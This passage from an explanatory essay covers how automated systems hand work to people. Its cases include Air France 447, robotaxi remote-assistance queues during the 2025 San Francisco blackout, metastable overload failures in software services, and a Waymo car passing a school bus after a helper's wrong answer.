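In a partial handover, the person needs to know which tasks and protections the machine has given up. After the autopilot disconnected on Flight 447, the computers still helped to control the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose), but its roll responded directly to the stick. The copilot made large movements to keep the wings level while raising the nose. BEA suggests he may have had difficulty with the different responses, though it offers this as only one possible explanation. The aircraft had also lost the protection that normally prevents a stall, and he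 may not have realised this.

### Practising and doing without a person

Practice can help with both physical skill and understanding. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. The one-second improvement between a driver's first and second takeover supports the case for practice, but does not show how long the benefit lasts.

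The practice also has to resemble the real event. Simulator exercises had taught the two copilots on flight 447 about stalls, but at low altitude and when they expected the warning. At cruising altitude, the margin before a stall is much smaller. BEA also found that crews often knew roughly which failure was coming, so the exercises did not reproduce the shock of a real one. Instructors could vary the fault and its timing, but they can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

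The remaining option is a fallback that works without a person. Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and cheap. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

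An automatic fallback can also give a person time to think. On flight 447, the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. In principle, an automatic system could have held the nose at a normal cruising angle during that time, because it can measure this angle without airspeed. It would also have had to increase the thrust, because the engines had slowed shortly before the failure. Their fans were turning at 84% of the reference speed, and level flight needed 95%. Without that increase, the aircraft would gradually have lost speed or height.

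## Remote helpers, and what happens when many systems ask at once

A robotaxi has no driver on board, so when its software can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to a person in an operations centre. This person provides remote assistance, which means giving advice or confirmation but not driving the car. A small team can support a large fleet because few cars need help at once, but during a citywide power cut, hundreds may need it within minutes.

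### What the helper sees and may do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote help works at Alphabet's robotaxi company. Suppose a car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car sends a helper a question about which lane to avoid. The helper can watch live pictures from the outside cameras, look at a 3D model of what the car has detected, and rewind the recordings. The helper can then answer the question, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane, or propose a path.

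The car's own software keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout. While the car waits for an answer, it keeps processing sensor data, and it can drive on before one arrives if the scene becomes clear. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo says that the vast majority of requests end this way. The software can also delay or reject advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

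Waymo's remote helpers respond only when a car sends a request and do not watch cars continuously, so they are unlikely to catch a silent failure in which the software makes an error with high confidence. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of this system when the public needs someone to intervene urgently.

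Tesla gives its helpers more power. As a last resort, they can take over a stopped car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but told Markey in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

### Network delay and the wait for a free person

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long messages take to travel between a car and a remote helper. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, lists average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported a longest delay of 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

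Markey's office considers these delays a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. With a 300-millisecond delay, a remote driver might brake too late for a child who runs into the road. But a car with remote assistance brakes by itself, and an answer about which lane cones have closed is still correct 300 milliseconds later.

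The wait for a free helper can be far longer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo says a car normally gets its answer within seconds. If each answer took a helper 30 seconds, 70 helpers could answer 140 requests a minute, or one from each car about every 21 minutes.

Outsiders can't tell whether that is enough, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers step in. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Those figures show that the kinds of help its cars need have changed, but not whether the cars need help less often.

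### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a helper to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

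| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From about noon | Some signals are dark, but the cars have no notable problems with them |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |

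Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a more critical account, based on a public hearing in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which is 4% of 1,593 and matches Waymo's figure.

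The same account's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis can't be right, because only 829 were in the area. The figure probably comes from the 1,593 stops, and one car can stop several times. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some may have been due to congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour or ordinary traffic, and nobody has reviewed each stop to check whether the car needed help.

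This caveat is reasonable, though Waymo has an interest in making the number look less serious. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, the cars would have made most crossings without a long wait.

The count also leaves out how long each stop lasted. A two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once, so we know only that the stops totaled at least 53 hours. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

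Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with the helpers. In Wuhan, a lost link probably stopped the cars, but in San Francisco the link was working and the helpers were busy. A fallback that depends on detecting a broken connection won't start when the helpers are just busy. According to the filing, cars wait until a helper deals with their request, and no time limit is mentioned. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a helper doesn't respond, whatever the reason.

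### A worked example of the queue

A simple model shows how the wait can grow from seconds to minutes. The figures are assumptions, because Waymo does not publish the real ones. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, and each needs help after every 5 minutes of driving. Each answer takes a helper 30 seconds, and 33 helpers are available for these cars, so together they can give 66 answers a minute.

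If no car had to wait for a free helper, the fleet would send about 145 requests a minute, more than twice what the helpers can answer. The queue stops growing once enough cars are waiting, because a car stopped at one junction doesn't reach the next and so sends no new requests. In an ordinary queue, requests would keep arriving at the same rate and the queue would grow without limit.

The helpers then give each car an answer every 800/66 = 12.1 minutes on average. The car drives for 5 of those minutes and is stationary for the rest:

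time from request to answer = 800/66 − 5 = 7.1 minutes

At any moment, about 470 of the 800 cars are stationary. Even when the helper is abroad, the network adds only about half a second to the 7 minutes.

| Situation | Time from request to answer | Cars stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7.1 minutes | 470 of 800 |
| Cars ask half as often | 2.1 minutes | 140 of 800 |
| Twice as many helpers, or answers that take half as long | 1.1 minutes | 140 of 800 |
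| Half the cars leave the road | 1.1 minutes | 70 of 400 |
| Cars ask a quarter as often | 0.5 minutes | 20 of 800 |

Halving the requests has the same effect on traffic as doubling the staff. With fewer requests, each wait is twice as long as it would be with more staff, but there are half as many waits, so 140 cars are stationary in both cases. Software can reduce requests across a whole fleet at once, while finding and training 33 more helpers takes much longer.

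The last row could describe an ordinary day, when each car needs help after 20 minutes of driving. The helpers get about 39 requests a minute, and chance alone would rarely take this above 60, because different cars meet different problems. A team large enough for that variation can still be far too small in a blackout, which is a shared cause that affects every car, like the blocked pipes that can silence several boiler sensors at once.

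The queue also grows quickly. If all 800 cars are moving when the extra requests begin, about 155 are stopped after two minutes and 400 after ten. On 20 December, Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge, so an earlier warning could have made a large difference. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. In the model, this change moves the fleet from the first row of the table towards the last. The cars then cross more junctions without confirmation, which is better only if the software is usually right, or if a late answer would do more harm than an occasional mistake. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, but it has not published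 how often they prevented an error.

### When the overload outlasts its cause

In the model, the queue shrinks once the lights come back and the cars request help less often. Computer services don't always recover like this. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that a feedback loop sustains after the original trigger has gone. This differs from a metastable circuit, where feedback ends the indecision.

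The loop often consists of retries. Programs usually resend a request if they get no answer within a set time, which works well when the network has lost a single message. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. If a brief problem slows it so much that every request times out and each program tries once more, it receives 560 a second. The extra requests keep it slow, so the next ones time out too. As long as every request leads to a retry, the service could not catch up until new requests fell below 150 a second.

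Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handled 10 requests a second on average and normally received 9.5. Programs waited 9 seconds for an answer and then retried up to three times. They raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned it to 9.5, but the queue was still full ten minutes later.

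This happens because programs time out after 9 seconds, but a new request waits 10 seconds when about 100 are in the queue. The server spends its time on answers that arrive too late to use, while retries refill the queue. Without retries, a queue of 100 would shrink by 0.5 requests a second and clear in a little over three minutes. When the researchers limited new requests to 8 a second, the simulated server recovered quickly.

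*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, lists 22 such failures at 11 organisations, found by searching public incident reports. Retries were part of the loop in more than half, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service in a decade were of this kind. Companies choose which incidents to describe in public, so these figures can't show how common the problem is overall.

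Some loops reduce a system's capacity instead of adding requests. In February 2022, a cache (a fast store of recently used data) at Slack, the workplace messaging service, lost some of its contents. More requests then went to the database and overloaded it, so the cache could not refill from it.

Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to these failures but thought the 2021 paper overstated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about similar problems. The criticism seems fair, and it also suggests the problem isn't limited to computers.

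The San Francisco overload was not necessarily metastable. The signals were still dark when the requests surged, so the original cause was still there, and Waymo doesn't say whether waiting cars sent their requests again. But retries could easily turn a queue for human helpers into a metastable failure. Suppose each waiting car in the model repeats its request every 2 minutes, and the helpers answer every copy because they can't tell it from a new request. During a 7-minute wait, a car sends three extra copies, so three-quarters of the helpers' work is wasted. They now give only 16.5 useful answers a minute, and the wait becomes

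800/16.5 − 5 = 43 minutes

During those 43 minutes, the cars send many more copies of their requests, so the wait keeps growing. If the cars don't withdraw these requests when the lights come back, the helpers keep answering questions about signals that are working again.

### Refusing, sorting and spacing requests

The most direct remedy is load shedding, or refusing some requests immediately so that the system can answer the others in time. A web service can return an error within milliseconds, and the user can try again later. A robotaxi company can stop accepting trips and take cars off the road, as Waymo did at 5:55 PM. In the model, if each car needs help after 5 minutes of driving, 33 helpers can support only about 360 cars, so about 440 of the 800 would have to leave the road.

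It is better to start parking cars before help requests queue up, because a car may need to cross several junctions with failed traffic lights to reach a parking place. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its helpers are and offers fewer robotaxis if necessary. It can also bring in more helpers or transfer requests to another centre.

A car also needs a fallback when the company refuses its request for help. At a dark junction, it could turn right and park if the way is clear, instead of waiting in the traffic lane. It could do the same if its request stays in the queue for longer than a fixed time, such as one minute.

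Giving some requests priority protects the people who would suffer most from a delay. Suppose 5% of the requests in the model are urgent, for example because a car is blocking an ambulance. If helpers always answer these first, the urgent requests take about 30 seconds and the others take 7.5 minutes instead of 7.1. The small extra delay is well worth it, but this works only if someone knows which requests are urgent, and a car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance.

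Emergency workers can report this by phone, but Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the surge had also delayed its hotline for first responders. City officials said that in one case a response took almost an hour. The hotline therefore needs its own staff, who don't also handle requests from cars. Waymo says it has given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

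A program can space out its retries by waiting one second before the first, two before the second and four before the third. Adding some random variation to these waits helps keep programs that failed together from retrying together. The waits reduce the load only while they last, so it also helps to limit the total number of retries. If the service that normally gets 280 requests a second allowed retries for no more than 5% of them, it would receive at most 294, which is within its capacity of 300.

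A queue should also discard work that nobody needs any more. Each request can include a deadline, so the server skips the request if the answer would come too late. In a robotaxi fleet, each car should have only one open request, which it updates or withdraws when the scene changes.

### A quick answer that was wrong

Even a prompt answer can cause harm. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

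The car then sent a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper, who worked in Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB is still investigating the cause.

The car had selected the safe action before it requested help, and the answer caused it to abandon that action. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this case casts doubt on that claim. The car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist itself, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer about the thing it needed help with.

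Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo's helpers are in a real sense drivers, though not full remote drivers. The Austin case partly supports him, because a single word from the helper was enough to start the car moving, even though the helper never touched the controls.

Markey's office also asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old pictures. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this one was in the United States. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was already stopped with its lights flashing before the car sent its request.

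One safeguard is for the car to combine the answer with its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car is 90% sure the signals are active, and that helpers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 15.5%

If passing an active school bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever this probability is above 1%. It could ask a second helper, and if that person independently answered "No" too, the probability would fall to 0.4%. Second opinions add to the helpers' work, so they suit questions where a wrong answer could kill someone and the car can safely wait.

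A wrong answer from a helper may explain only some of Waymo's problems with school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that, when the investigation opened, the company's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin for improperly passing school buses, including at least four after a software update in November 2025. Waymo replied that its cars safely meet thousands of school buses a week, that none of these incidents involved a collision, and that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around the district's buses. These totals can't be compared directly because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, and Waymo did not give comparable rates.

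In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the company's vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the agency is examining whether the recall worked.
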